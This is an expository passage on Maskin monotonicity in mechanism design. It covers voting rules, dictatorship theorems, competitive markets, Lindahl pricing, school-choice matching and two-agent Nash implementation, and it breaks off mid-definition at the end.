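Most familiar voting rules violate monotonicity, which lets a rule drop an outcome only if that outcome has fallen in somebody's ranking. Almost every rule that selects exactly one outcome violates it too. But among economic rules, the stable assignment of students to schools satisfies monotonicity, and competitive markets and a method of paying for public goods satisfy it after a small correction.

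### Familiar voting rules

Plurality rule elects the candidate whom the most voters rank first. In this example, two of the seven voters rank the candidates differently in state 2 than in state 1.

| Voters | Ranking in state 1 | Ranking in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| Two | b, c, a | b, c, a |
| Two | c, b, a | b, c, a |

In state 1, a wins with three first places, against two each for b and c. In state 2, b wins with four first places. But a has not fallen in anyone's ranking, since the voters who changed their minds put a last in both states. A monotonic rule would therefore have to choose a in state 2 as well.

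The Borda count fails in a similar way. Suppose three voters rank the candidates a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, b gets twelve points, a gets eleven and c gets seven. If the two voters who favour b switch to b, a, c, every voter still ranks b in the same place, but a rises to thirteen points and beats b.

Rules based on head-to-head votes can also fail monotonicity. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats each of the others in a majority vote between the two. Some rules accept only the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, as Copeland's rule does by counting head-to-head victories. If three voters rank the candidates a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. There is no Condorcet winner, but the rule must still accept someone. Suppose it accepts a, and the voter with the ranking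 b, c, a switches to c, b, a. That voter still ranks a last, so a monotonic rule would still accept a. But c now beats both rivals, so the rule must accept only c. The example is symmetric, so the same argument works if the rule accepts b or c.

Maskin and Sjostrom point out that these rules can't be weakly implemented either, even though weak implementation lets the designer leave out some acceptable outcomes. In the plurality example, a is the only acceptable outcome in state 1, so any narrower rule must also choose a there. A monotonic rule that does so must also choose a in state 2, where a is unacceptable.

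A scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking, as plurality and Borda do. Doğan and Koray (2015), in *Maskin-monotonic scoring rules*, show that with at least three voters and at least three candidates, no scoring rule is monotonic unless there are more candidates than voters, which is rare in elections. They set aside the case of four voters and three candidates, where plurality is monotonic. A winner there always has at least two of the four first places, and as long as the winner keeps them, other candidates can tie but not overtake.

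With m candidates and n voters, where m is larger than n, a scoring rule is monotonic exactly when its top k places all earn the same points for some k greater than m(n − 1)/n. With four candidates and three voters, k must exceed 2⅔, so first, second and third place must count equally. Only the antiplurality rule does this, and under it each voter in effect votes against the candidate they rank last. Three voters can vote against at most three of the four candidates, so the winners are those with no votes against them. A winner who doesn't fall in anyone's ranking still has no votes against them and still wins, so the rule is monotonic.

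### Strength of feeling

A utilitarian rule picks the outcome with the greatest total utility. Suppose Alice gets 10 units of utility from outcome a and none from b, while Bob and Carol each get 4 from b and none from a. The totals are 10 for a and 8 for b, so the rule picks a. In a second state Alice gets only 6 from a, so the rule picks b.

No mechanism can make this distinction. Alice prefers a to b in both states, and Bob and Carol prefer b, so any messages that form an equilibrium in one state also form one in the other. Serrano proves more generally that implementable rules are ordinal under every solution concept that depends only on how agents rank outcomes. Dominant strategies and the usual refinements of Nash equilibrium also depend only on rankings, so switching to them doesn't make utilitarian rules implementable.

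When outcomes include payments, a person's ranking of them can reflect how strongly that person feels. Someone who values a bridge at $10 prefers paying $9 for the bridge to having no bridge, while someone who values it at $6 does not. A designer can therefore hope to maximise total value measured in money, though not total happiness.

### Rules that name a single winner

Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite proved a more general impossibility result in 1977. Suppose that agents may have any ranking without ties. Then any monotonic social choice function that picks at least three different outcomes across the possible states is dictatorial, meaning that one agent always gets their favourite among the outcomes the function ever picks.

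The usual proof first shows that a monotonic function is strategy-proof. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) gives a short version. Suppose an agent can gain by lying: their true ranking leads to *a*, but a false ranking leads to *b*, which they truly prefer. The proof then moves *b* to the top of the agent's true ranking and leaves everyone else's ranking unchanged.

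- Compared with the true ranking, a has not fallen, because b was already above it. The function must pick a.
- Compared with the false ranking, b has not fallen, because it is now at the top. The function must pick b.

A function cannot pick both, so the agent could not have gained by lying. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then makes the function dictatorial.

Conversely, every strategy-proof function is monotonic. Suppose the function picks *a*, and one agent's ranking changes without *a* falling below any alternative it was above. If the outcome became *c*, strategy-proofness would require the agent to prefer *a* to *c* before the change and *c* to *a* afterwards, so *a* would have fallen below *c*. The outcome therefore stays *a*, and changing the agents' rankings one at a time extends this to any number of agents. According to *Stability of Aggregation Procedures, Ultrafilters, and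 Simple Games* (Muller 1982), the 1977 paper established this equivalence under the name "Strong Positive Association".

Laffont and Maskin conclude that, for single-valued rules with unrestricted preferences, a designer gains nothing by using Nash equilibrium instead of dominant strategies. Even if the agents know each other's preferences perfectly, the designer cannot use that knowledge.

Serrano also gives a direct proof that shows how the dictator emerges. The proof assumes that the function picks an outcome whenever everyone ranks it first. A monotonic function meets this condition for every outcome it ever picks, because moving that outcome to the top of everyone's ranking cannot stop the function from picking it.

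1. Let everyone rank a first and b last, so the function picks a. Move b up to the top of one agent's ranking after another. By the end everyone ranks b first, and the function picks b. Monotonicity allows the outcome to change only when b passes a in somebody's ranking. Call that agent j.
2. Return to the moment before b passes a for agent j. Agents who moved before j rank b first and a second, j ranks a first and b second, and the remaining agents rank a first and b last. Now lower a to last place for those who moved before j, and to just above b for those who come after. If j ranked b above a, the function would still pick b, because b has not fallen for anyone. Putting a back above b for j can change the outcome only to a. It must do so, since otherwise the function would also have picked b before the lowering.
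3. Take a third outcome c and rearrange the rankings so that everyone puts c above b, without moving any outcome past a. The function still picks a.
4. Move a below b for the agents after j, so that everyone except j ranks a last. The outcome can only be a or b. If it were b, it would remain b after c moved to the top of every ranking, but the function must then pick c. The outcome is therefore a.
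5. The function now picks a although only j wants it. Any state in which j ranks a first is reachable from here without a falling, so the function picks a whenever j ranks it first.

By the same argument, for every other outcome there is an agent with this power. Two different agents cannot have it for different outcomes, because each might rank their own outcome first and the rule can choose only one. Agent j therefore has this power for every outcome, which makes j a dictator.

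### Ties and Pareto optimality

Monotonicity is even more restrictive if agents may rank the outcomes in any order, including with ties. Tatsuyoshi Saijo showed in 1987 that every monotonic function is then constant. Suppose a function picks a in one state and b in another. Consider a third state in which all agents are indifferent between a and b and prefer both to every other outcome. Neither has fallen in any agent's ranking compared with the state where the function picked it, so monotonicity requires the function to pick both. Since it can pick only one, a and b must be the same outcome.

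This argument rules out even dictatorship. A dictator may want a in one state and b in another, and be indifferent between them in a third. In the third state, a single-valued rule has to drop at least one of them even though neither has fallen, which violates monotonicity.

Ties also prevent monotonic rules from guaranteeing full Pareto optimality, even if the rules accept several outcomes. Leonid Hurwicz and David Schmeidler proved this in 1978 for settings where agents may have any ranking, with or without ties. Suppose a monotonic rule accepts a in a state where no outcome is everybody's favourite. Some agent j must prefer another outcome, b. Now suppose every other agent's ranking changes only by moving b level with a. Then a is not Pareto-optimal, because j prefers b and the others are indifferent. But a has not fallen in anyone's ranking, so the rule must still accept it.

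These three results depend on different assumptions:

| Result | Rankings the proof uses | Does it need a single-valued rule? | Does it need three outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monotonic function is dictatorial | every ranking without ties | yes | yes |
| A monotonic function is constant | ties for first place between any two outcomes | yes | no |
| No monotonic rule is fully Pareto-optimal | ties between any two outcomes | no | no |

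Majority rule avoids the dictatorship result when there are only two outcomes, the number of voters is odd and no voter is indifferent. The winner keeps its majority unless some voter turns against it, so the rule is monotonic. With at least three voters it also satisfies no veto power, so Maskin's theorem applies. If voters can be indifferent, majority rule is no longer monotonic. Suppose one voter prefers x, another prefers y and a third is indifferent. The vote is tied, so the rule accepts both outcomes. If the supporter of x then becomes indifferent, y wins by one vote to none. Monotonicity requires the rule to keep accepting x, because x has not fallen below y in any voter's ranking.

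### Accepting several outcomes

An outcome is weakly Pareto-optimal if no other outcome is better for everyone. The weak Pareto rule, which accepts all such outcomes, is monotonic on any domain. If it accepts a, then for every other outcome b, at least one agent likes a at least as much as b. If preferences change but a doesn't fall relative to b in that agent's ranking, the agent still likes a at least as much, so the rule still accepts a. The rule also satisfies no veto power, because when all agents but one rank an outcome first, no other outcome can be better for everyone. With three or more agents, Maskin's canonical mechanism therefore implements the rule.

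The achievement is modest, because the rule accepts any alternative that at least one agent ranks first. In the plurality example, it accepts at least a and b in both states, and all three candidates in state 1. Full implementation makes each accepted candidate an equilibrium outcome, so the outcome depends on which equilibrium the voters reach.

Rules that accept several outcomes can also conflict with individual rights. Suppose rankings are strict and a monotonic rule accepts only x whenever everyone ranks x first. Such a rule must be Pareto-optimal. If it accepted b when everyone preferred a to b, it would still accept b after a moved to the top of every ranking, since a was already above b, contradicting the requirement that it then accept only a. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that no Pareto-optimal rule can satisfy minimal liberty, which gives each of at least two people the final say over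 some pair of outcomes. Maskin and Sjostrom credit Bezalel Peleg with concluding that monotonic rules of this kind cannot satisfy it either.

Set-monotonicity is a more useful condition than Maskin's if the goal is only to discourage lying. The condition, used in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* (2010), requires the set of chosen outcomes to stay the same when only unchosen outcomes fall in voters' rankings. With strict rankings, the Pareto rule and several rules that elect Condorcet winners satisfy it. These rules are strategy-proof in the limited sense that no voter can get a clearly better set by lying. The Condorcet rules still violate Maskin's condition, so they cannot be implemented in Nash equilibrium.

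### Restricting the possible preferences

The impossibility proofs all change agents' rankings in convenient ways, so they fail if the designer knows that agents could not have those rankings.

Suppose residents must choose where on a street to put a public facility. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each has an ideal location and likes other places less the farther they lie from it in either direction. If three residents' ideal locations are at 2, 5 and 9, the median rule picks 5. Now suppose their preferences change, but 5 falls in no one's ranking relative to any other location. The resident at 2 must still like nothing to the right of 5 better than 5, so their new ideal location cannot be beyond 5. Similarly, the resident at 9 cannot move their ideal location below 5, and the resident at 5 must keep theirs. The median stays at 5, so the rule is monotonic.

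The proof that monotonic functions are constant fails here because a single-peaked preference never has two favourites. The median rule is not dictatorial, and it satisfies the no-veto-power condition because two residents out of three with the same ideal location determine the median. It is implementable in Nash equilibrium by Maskin's theorem, and it is also strategy-proof. *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory* (2014) restates Hervé Moulin's theorem that median rules are the only strategy-proof rules on this domain that choose efficiently and treat all voters alike. Some of these rules add fixed extra votes before taking the median.

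Single-peaked preferences allow good rules, but any function that is Nash implementable on the full single-peaked domain is still strategy-proof. This is because Nash implementation requires monotonicity, and Klaus and Bochet (2013), in *The relation between monotonicity and strategy-proofness*, show that every monotonic function on that domain is strategy-proof. A strategy-proof function, however, may not be monotonic unless the domain excludes ties.

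Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Maskin found a general condition in 1979, which they called richness. Take two outcomes a and b and two states θ and θ′, and suppose that b does not improve relative to a for anyone from θ to θ′. A rich domain then contains a third state in which a has not fallen compared with θ and b has not fallen compared with θ′. If a function picked a in θ and b in θ′, monotonicity would force it to pick both in the third state, which a function cannot do. So if one agent's false report changes the outcome from a to b, b must have improved relative to a between that agent's true ranking and the reported one. The agent therefore truly liked a at least as well as b and did not gain by lying.

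Monotonic functions on rich domains are therefore strategy-proof. Laffont and Maskin note that one rich domain is the set of all continuous, convex preferences under which people want more of every good. Convexity here means that people like any mixture of two bundles at least as well as the worse of the two. Narrower families often aren't rich. With Cobb–Douglas preferences over two goods, for example, utility is x₁ᵅx₂¹⁻ᵅ, where α measures how much the person cares about good 1. If a person has some of both goods, any change in α makes them prefer some bundle to their own that they didn't prefer before. The third state that richness requires therefore doesn't exist, so a single-valued rule can be monotonic without being strategy-proof.

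### Competitive markets

In a competitive equilibrium, everyone faces the same prices, each consumer buys the best bundle they can afford, and total demand doesn't exceed the amounts available. The Walrasian rule accepts every allocation that arises in such an equilibrium.

Serrano shows with a Cobb–Douglas example that the rule is not strategy-proof. Consumer i starts with 3 units of good 1 and 9 of good 2, while consumer j starts with 9 and 3. If each consumer's utility is x₁x₂, the two goods have equal prices and both consumers end up with 6 units of each. If j's utility were x₁²x₂, so that j cared more about good 1, its price would rise to 13/9 of the price of good 2. Consumer j would then get 96/13 units of good 1 and 16/3 of good 2, or roughly 7.4 and 5.3. Under j's original preferences, this bundle gives a utility of about 39.4 instead of 36. Consumer j therefore gains by pretending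 to want good 1 more, because j owns most of it and its price rises.

The rule is still monotonic in this example. Initially, j prefers 6 units of each good to 7 units of good 1 and 5 of good 2. When j's utility really changes to x₁²x₂, this preference reverses, so monotonicity allows the rule to drop the old allocation.

The general argument applies whenever everyone receives some of every good and preferences are strictly convex, meaning that people prefer mixtures to extremes. Suppose an allocation is competitive, and preferences then change without the allocation falling in anyone's ranking relative to another feasible allocation. If a consumer now preferred another affordable bundle, strict convexity implies that they would also prefer a small step towards it. A small enough step is feasible because everyone else has some of each good to give up. The consumer's old bundle would then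 have fallen relative to a feasible alternative, which contradicts the assumption, so the allocation must still be competitive at the old prices.

At the boundary of the feasible set, where one consumer has all of some good, even a small step may be impossible. Suppose Alice and Bob each own 5 apples and 10 loaves, and Bob values an apple at half a loaf. In state 1, Alice values an apple at one loaf. The competitive price of an apple is one loaf, so Bob sells all his apples and Alice ends up with 10 apples and 5 loaves. In state 2, Alice values an apple at two loaves. At the old price she would want to trade all her loaves for apples, giving her 15, but only 10 exist. The price rises to two loaves, and she ends up with 10 apples and no loaves.

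But the original allocation has not fallen in either person's ranking of the feasible allocations. Alice already had every apple, so no feasible alternative could give her more. Since apples have become more valuable to her, none of these alternatives has become more attractive relative to the original. Monotonicity therefore requires the rule to keep the original allocation, but the Walrasian rule drops it because of how Alice ranks bundles with more apples than exist.

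The constrained Walrasian rule fixes this by letting consumers choose only among affordable bundles that don't exceed the economy's total supply. Alice then asks for at most 10 apples, so the old allocation at a price of one loaf remains acceptable in state 2. But the rule becomes less precise, since in state 2 it accepts every price from half a loaf to two loaves. At all of these prices, Bob is willing to sell his apples and Alice is willing to buy them.

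Maskin and Sjostrom describe the constrained Walrasian rule as the smallest monotonic extension of the Walrasian rule. With at least three consumers, the no-veto-power condition holds automatically, so the constrained rule is implementable in Nash equilibrium. The original rule is already monotonic where every competitive allocation gives everyone some of every good. Serrano gives the example of an economy in which all goods are essential for survival and everyone starts with some of each.

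### Paying for public goods

Everyone receives the same quantity of a public good, such as street lighting, so people have a reason to understate how much they want it and let others pay. In 1919 the economist Erik Lindahl proposed charging each person a personal price per unit, chosen so that the prices add up to the unit cost and everyone asks for the same quantity. Each person's price then equals the value they put on one more unit, so the combined value of that unit equals its cost, as efficiency requires.

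These prices are hard to find when people may lie about their values. According to Van Essen and Walker's *A Simple Market-Like Allocation Mechanism for Public Goods* (2015), the first mechanism for public goods with Pareto-efficient Nash equilibria was Theodore Groves and John Ledyard's, in 1977. But its equilibrium payments generally differed from Lindahl's. In 1979 Hurwicz designed a mechanism that produced Lindahl's outcomes, and Walker's *A Simple Incentive Compatible Scheme for Attaining Lindahl Allocations* (1981) presents a simpler one.

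Suppose three agents face a cost of 6 per unit. When G units are available, one more small amount is worth 4 − G per unit to agent 1, 5 − G to agent 2 and 6 − G to agent 3. In Walker's mechanism each agent i announces a number rᵢ, which may be negative, and the quantity is the sum G = r₁ + r₂ + r₃. The personal prices per unit are

p₁ = 2 + r₃ − r₂, p₂ = 2 + r₁ − r₃ and p₃ = 2 + r₂ − r₁.

The 2 is an equal share of the unit cost. The other terms cancel when we add the prices, so the payments always cover the cost exactly. An agent's own message doesn't affect their own price, but it can move G to any level. Each agent therefore acts like a shopper who faces a fixed price and chooses how much to buy. In equilibrium, the value of one more unit must equal the price for all three:

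4 − G = 2 + r₃ − r₂
5 − G = 2 + r₁ − r₃
6 − G = 2 + r₂ − r₁

Adding the three equations gives 15 − 3G = 6, so G = 3. The prices must then be 1, 2 and 3. The only messages that produce them are r₁ = 2/3, r₂ = 5/3 and r₃ = 2/3. The agents pay 3, 6 and 9, which covers the total cost of 18.

Agent 1 could get a fourth unit by raising r₁ by one, but that unit would cost 1 and be worth only 0.5 to agent 1. Asking for less would not help either, because each of the first three units is worth at least its price. The same holds for the other agents at their own prices, so nobody gains by deviating.

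The mechanism needs only one number from each agent for each public good. Maskin and Sjostrom report that no smooth mechanism with Pareto-efficient equilibria can use fewer. The drawback of this simplicity is that messages away from equilibrium can make no sense. For example, if every agent announces −1, the mechanism prescribes −3 units of the public good. Lindahl's rule has the same boundary problem as the Walrasian rule, and a constrained version again fixes it.

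Walker's equilibria are also unstable, as *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms* (Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker, 2012) explains. In the example, agent 1's best reply is r₁ = 2 − 2r₃, agent 2's is r₂ = 3 − 2r₁ and agent 3's is r₃ = 4 − 2r₂. If agent 3 announces a number that is 0.1 too high, agent 1 goes 0.2 too low, and agent 2 then goes 0.4 too high. Agents who keep adjusting to each other's last message move farther from equilibrium each time.

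The example also shows what Nash implementation adds when each agent's utility is the value they place on the public good plus their money. Laffont and Maskin found that, for single-valued rules under some regularity conditions, Nash equilibrium and dominant strategies allow exactly the same decisions about how much of the good to provide, but different payments. Under Nash equilibrium, payments may depend on the quantity and on the value of one more unit to each agent. Lindahl's payments have this form, since each agent pays that value times the quantity. The dominant-strategy mechanisms of Vickrey, Clarke and Groves can support the same efficient quantity, but their payments generally don't balance.

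### Stable matching

In school choice, students rank schools, and each school has a fixed priority order over students. A matching is stable if no student prefers another school that has a free seat or has admitted someone with lower priority. The rule that accepts all stable matchings is monotonic. Suppose a matching is stable and students' preferences then change, but no school moves above a student's assigned school in that student's ranking. Any school a student now prefers to their assigned one is a school they preferred before, so the matching is still stable.

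A rule that picks only the stable matching that students like best is not monotonic. In the following example, each school has one seat. School A gives priority to student 1, then 3, then 2. School B gives priority to student 2, then 1, then 3. School C's priorities don't matter.

| Student | Ranking in state 1 | Ranking in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C | B, A, C |
| 2 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
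| 3 | A, B, C | C, A, B |

In state 1, the only stable matching sends student 1 to A, student 2 to B and student 3 to C. Students 1 and 2 would like to swap, but student 3 would then have a better claim to A than student 2. In state 2, student 3 no longer wants A, so the swap is stable and gives everyone their first choice. A rule that picks the students' best stable matching therefore drops the original matching, even though it has not fallen in any student's ranking. The rule that accepts all stable matchings still accepts the original, along with the new one.

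Haluk Ergin and Tayfun Sönmez showed in 2006 that the Boston mechanism, which was already in use, implements the full set of stable matchings. Students rank the schools, and each school first admits students who ranked it first, in order of priority. Schools with seats left then consider students who ranked them second, and so on, and every admission is final. If students know each other's preferences and the priorities, the Nash equilibrium outcomes are exactly the matchings that are stable under their true preferences.

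Every stable matching is an equilibrium outcome. Suppose each student ranks their assigned school first, so that everyone gets in during the first round. A student who prefers another school cannot get in by ranking it first, because stability means that students with higher priority have filled it. Every equilibrium outcome is also stable. If an outcome is unstable, some student prefers a school that has a free seat or has admitted someone with lower priority. That student would have got a seat by ranking the school first, so the rankings were not an equilibrium.

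Honest rankings need not be an equilibrium. If all three students rank honestly in state 1, student 1 gets B, student 3 gets A, and student 2 gets C. Student 2 can get B by ranking it first, because student 2 has the highest priority there.

The stable rule violates no veto power. In state 1, sending student 1 to B and student 2 to A gives two of the three students their first choice, but the matching is unstable because of student 3. Maskin's sufficient conditions therefore don't cover this case, but the Boston mechanism still implements the rule without an integer game. This requires each family to predict how the others will rank the schools, which is a demanding assumption in a large city.

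## Two agents, and the exact conditions for Nash implementation, 1978 to 1992

The sufficient conditions in Maskin's theorem apply only to groups of three or more agents, although many contracts and disputes involve just two. Even in larger groups, they don't cover rules that violate the no-veto-power condition, some of which, like the stable matching rule, are implementable. Economists closed both gaps between 1978 and 1992.

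### When two reports disagree

With only two agents, the canonical mechanism can't identify a dissenter. If Alice reports state 1 and Bob reports state 2, either of them could be the one lying. The outcome must therefore give Alice no reason to lie in state 2 and Bob no reason to lie in state 1.

Every mechanism for two agents faces this requirement. Let a be acceptable in state θ and a′ in state θ′. Some pair of messages (m₁, m₂) is then an equilibrium in θ and yields a, and another pair (m₁′, m₂′) is an equilibrium in θ′ and yields a′. Let b be the outcome when agent 1 sends m₁ and agent 2 sends m₂′. In state θ′, agent 1 could obtain b by switching from m₁′ to m₁, so agent 1 must like b no better than a′ there. In state θ, agent 2 could obtain b by switching from m₂ to m₂′, so agent 2 must like b no better than a there. An implementable rule therefore needs, for each such pair of states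 and outcomes, a common punishment b with

b ∈ L₁(a′, θ′) ∩ L₂(a, θ).

Maskin's energy game meets this condition. If Alice plays Top, her equilibrium choice in state 1, and Bob plays Right, his equilibrium choice in state 2, the outcome is coal, which Alice likes less than gas in state 2 and Bob likes less than oil in state 1. If Alice plays Bottom and Bob plays Left, the outcome is nuclear power, which Alice ranks last in state 1 and Bob ranks last in state 2. The authority never wants coal or nuclear power, but both serve as punishments in the game.

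Sometimes no punishment exists. Suppose there are only two outcomes, Alice prefers a, Bob prefers b, and the rule accepts both, as majority rule does in a tie. Full implementation then requires one equilibrium that yields a and another that yields b. Now suppose Alice sends her message from the equilibrium that yields a, and Bob sends his from the one that yields b. If the result is a, Alice could gain by switching to that message in the equilibrium that yields b. If the result is b, Bob could gain by switching to his in the equilibrium that yields a. So no mechanism can implement majority rule with two voters, even between two outcomes.

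The mismatched messages that lead to a punishment might also be an equilibrium in a third state. The punishment must then be one of the outcomes the rule allows in that state. John Moore and Rafael Repullo in 1990, and Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen in 1991, gave exact conditions for two agents that combine these requirements with a strengthened form of monotonicity.

### Why efficient rules for two agents are dictatorial

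Schmeidler and Hurwicz (1978), in *Construction of Outcome Functions Guaranteeing Existence and Pareto Optimality of Nash Equilibria*, looked for non-dictatorial mechanisms that have an equilibrium whatever people's preferences are, and only Pareto-optimal equilibria. Such mechanisms exist for three or more people if nobody is ever indifferent or if only weak Pareto optimality is required, but none exists for two people. Maskin proved the corresponding theorem about rules, which states that if two agents may have any strict ranking, every weakly Pareto-optimal rule that is implementable in Nash equilibrium is dictatorial.

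The proof needs only a few steps. Say that an agent can reach an outcome if changing their own message alone would produce it.

1. Take any pair of messages and any outcome a. At least one agent can reach a, or the pair already yields it. Otherwise, let x be the outcome of the pair, and consider a state in which both agents rank a first and x second. Neither can reach the only outcome they prefer to x, so the pair is an equilibrium. But both prefer a, so a weakly Pareto-optimal rule doesn't accept x.
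2. For each outcome a, one of the agents can obtain it whatever the other sends. If not, agent 2 has a message that keeps a out of agent 1's reach, and agent 1 has a message that keeps it out of agent 2's reach. When they send these two messages, neither can obtain a, which contradicts step 1.
3. The same agent has this power over every outcome. Suppose agent 1 could always obtain a and agent 2 could always obtain b. If agent 1 ranks a first and agent 2 ranks b first, an equilibrium would have to yield both. So there is no equilibrium, although full implementation requires one in every state.
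4. One agent can therefore obtain any outcome whatever the other sends, and gets a favourite outcome in every equilibrium.

This is harsher than the theorem of Muller and Satterthwaite, which applies only to single-valued rules with at least three outcomes. This result also covers rules that accept several outcomes, and it holds even when only two outcomes are possible.

The number of agents matters in step 2. With three agents, preventing agent 1 from reaching outcome a may require a particular pair of messages from agents 2 and 3, and preventing agent 2 from reaching it may require a particular pair from agents 1 and 3. If the two pairs require different messages from agent 3, no single message profile can include both.

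### The king-maker

Maskin's king-maker rule shows what a third agent makes possible. Agent 1 names one of the others as king, and the king picks the outcome. The rule accepts the favourite of every agent except the king-maker. Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, who extend the dictatorship theorem to altruistic agents in groups of any size, illustrate the rule with these rankings:

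| Agent 1 (king-maker) | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a, c, b | a, b, c | b, c, a |

The rule accepts a and b. In the one-round game, agent 1 names a king while agents 2 and 3 each name an outcome, and only the king's choice counts. In any equilibrium the king gets a favourite outcome, because otherwise the king could do better by naming a different one.

Each potential king's favourite is also an equilibrium outcome, even b, which agent 1 ranks last. Suppose agent 1 names agent 3 as king, and agents 2 and 3 both name b. Agent 3 gets its favourite, agent 1 would get b from either king, and agent 2 would prefer a but can't change the outcome, so no agent can gain by deviating alone. This equilibrium depends on agent 2 naming b, which does agent 2 no harm only because it isn't king.

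No agent can obtain every outcome in all circumstances. Agents 2 and 3 can each obtain any outcome only when agent 1 has named them, and agent 1 can choose only between the outcomes that agents 2 and 3 name. With just two agents, agent 1 could name only agent 2, who would be a dictator.

### Two people dividing goods

The dictatorship theorem also assumes that the agents could have any ranking of the outcomes. Two people dividing goods, each caring only about their own share, never agree on the best division. The designer can also punish both by giving them nothing. Maskin and Sjostrom report that in such an economy, with the usual assumptions about preferences, a rule is implementable if and only if it is monotonic and meets a very weak condition at the boundary of the feasible set.

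They give a mechanism for monotonic rules that never leave anyone with nothing. Alice and Bob each announce a state and an allocation that gives both of them something. The outcome is as follows:

- If their announcements are identical and the rule accepts the allocation in that state, they get it.
- If they agree about Bob's preferences but not about Alice's, Alice gets the bundle she proposed for herself, as long as the preferences Bob attributes to her would make it no better than the bundle he proposed for her. Bob gets nothing. The same applies with the names exchanged.
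- In every other case, both get nothing.

If both agents tell the truth, one who deviates gets either nothing or a bundle they like no better. If they agree on a false state and an allocation that is wrong in the true state, monotonicity guarantees that one of them has a preference reversal and gains by proposing the other bundle.

In all remaining cases, at least one of them gets nothing. Suppose Bob does. He can agree with Alice about her preferences, disagree about his own, and ask for half of the bundle she proposed for him. Half a bundle is worse than the whole under any preferences, so the mechanism gives it to him. Since Bob gains, the original messages weren't an equilibrium. The constrained Walrasian rule is therefore Nash implementable for two consumers who each start with some goods.

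Single-valued rules don't benefit. The set of possible preferences in this two-person economy is rich, so implementable functions are strategy-proof, and Lin Zhou proved in 1991 that every strategy-proof, Pareto-optimal function here is dictatorial. An exception is possible with a narrower set of preferences. Suppose there are two goods, and people want more of both as they get richer. The designer can draw a fixed downward-sloping line through the diagram of possible divisions and choose the one efficient division on it. Maskin and Sjostrom note that this function is monotonic, non-dictatorial and implementable.

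Monotonicity is often a mild requirement when a buyer and a seller trade a good for money. If the seller's cost of producing another unit rises, the seller starts to prefer a slightly smaller sale at a slightly lower payment to the deal the rule selected before. The old deal has fallen in the seller's ranking, so the rule may drop it. The exception is no trade, because no smaller sale exists. If a monotonic rule selects no trade, it must keep selecting it when the seller's cost rises or the buyer's valuation falls.

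### A compromise between two parties

When two parties dispute a single policy, there is no bundle to take away from either one. Echenique and Núñez (2026) propose a rule for such disputes in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*. For each party, a policy's score is the fraction of all policies that the party likes no better than that policy. A compromise is a policy that makes the lower of the two parties' scores as high as possible.

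Suppose policies lie between 0 and 1, and each party likes a policy less the farther it is from its ideal. If the ideals are 0 and 1, policy x scores 1 − x for party 1 and x for party 2, so the compromise, where the scores are equal, is 1/2. Now let party 2's ideal be 1/2. Its score for policies up to 1/2 becomes 2x, and the compromise moves to 1/3, where both scores are 2/3. But 1/2 has risen to the top of party 2's ranking and kept its place in party 1's, so a monotonic rule would still accept it. The compromise rule is therefore not monotonic and can't be implemented in Nash equilibrium. Under this rule, a party whose ideal is 1/2 would gain by claiming that its ideal is 1.

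Other efficient rules face a similar obstacle on this interval. The proof of the two-agent theorem doesn't carry over directly, because it uses a state in which both agents rank a first and x second. If preferences are continuous, policies very near a are almost as good as a, so x can't come second. Echenique and Núñez get round this by considering continuous mechanisms, in which small changes in messages cause only small changes in the outcome. (They also require compact message sets, which roughly means that messages can't grow without limit.)

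In a continuous mechanism, if neither party can reach a, neither can reach anything in some small interval around it. Both parties might have preferences that peak at x, apart from a narrow, higher peak at a within that interval. The messages that yield x are then an equilibrium, although both parties prefer a. The rest of the argument resembles Maskin's. It follows that any Pareto-optimal rule that a continuous mechanism implements is dictatorial.

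This result doesn't cover mechanisms whose outcomes jump, such as the canonical mechanism. Its proof also fails if the designer knows that each party's preferences have only one peak. For bargaining problems, Hannu Vartiainen had already shown in 2007 that no Pareto-optimal solution that treats the two sides symmetrically is implementable in Nash equilibrium. Echenique and Núñez get around these limits by implementing their compromise with a staged game of offers and counter-offers, and *Price & Choose* (2022) cites work by Laslier and colleagues that obtains better results by letting the mechanism choose at random.

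### When one agent can block the others

Rules that violate the no-veto-power condition can be quite natural. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) analyses a mechanism that averages people's reported probabilities. Suppose ten people report a probability of rain, and each wants the average to be as close as possible to their own belief. Nine believe the probability is 95% and one believes it is 50%. In equilibrium the nine report 100% and the tenth reports 0%, so the average is 90%, and nobody can bring it closer to their own belief. The tenth person has kept the other nine from their shared favourite, 95%, so the mechanism implements a rule that violates no veto power.

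In other cases the violation makes the canonical mechanism fail. Maskin and Sjostrom explain why with an example from Maskin (1985), in *The Theory of Implementation in Nash Equilibrium*. Three agents may have any strict ranking of a, b and c. The rule accepts a if a majority prefers it to b, and b if a majority prefers b to a. It also accepts c, but only if all three agents rank c first. Consider these two states:

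| State | Agent 1 | Agents 2 and 3 | The rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | b, a, c | a, b, c | a |
| t | b, c, a | c, a, b | a |

Suppose the true state is t, agents 2 and 3 announce state s with outcome a, and agent 1 dissents by proposing c. The canonical mechanism then gives c, because agent 1 ranks c below a in state s. Agents 2 and 3 like c best, so neither gains by changing their message. Agent 1 would rather have b but as a dissenter can obtain only a or c, and prefers c to a. The messages are therefore an equilibrium, although the rule doesn't accept c in state t.

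A different mechanism wouldn't help if agent 1 could still obtain c by deviating from an equilibrium that yields a in state s. The messages that produce c would be an equilibrium in state t for the same reasons. The designer must therefore ensure that any deviation by agent 1 from such an equilibrium still yields a.

In general, suppose the rule accepts a in state θ. Maskin and Sjostrom call an outcome c in Lⱼ(a, θ) awkward for agent j if there is some state θ′ in which

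- agent j likes nothing in Lⱼ(a, θ) better than c,
- every other agent ranks c first, and
- the rule doesn't accept c.

Let Cⱼ(a, θ) be what remains of agent j's lower contour set once the designer removes the awkward outcomes. Since no implementing mechanism can let an agent reach anything else, the proof that implementable rules are monotonic also works with these smaller sets. It yields a condition called strong monotonicity: for every a in F(θ),

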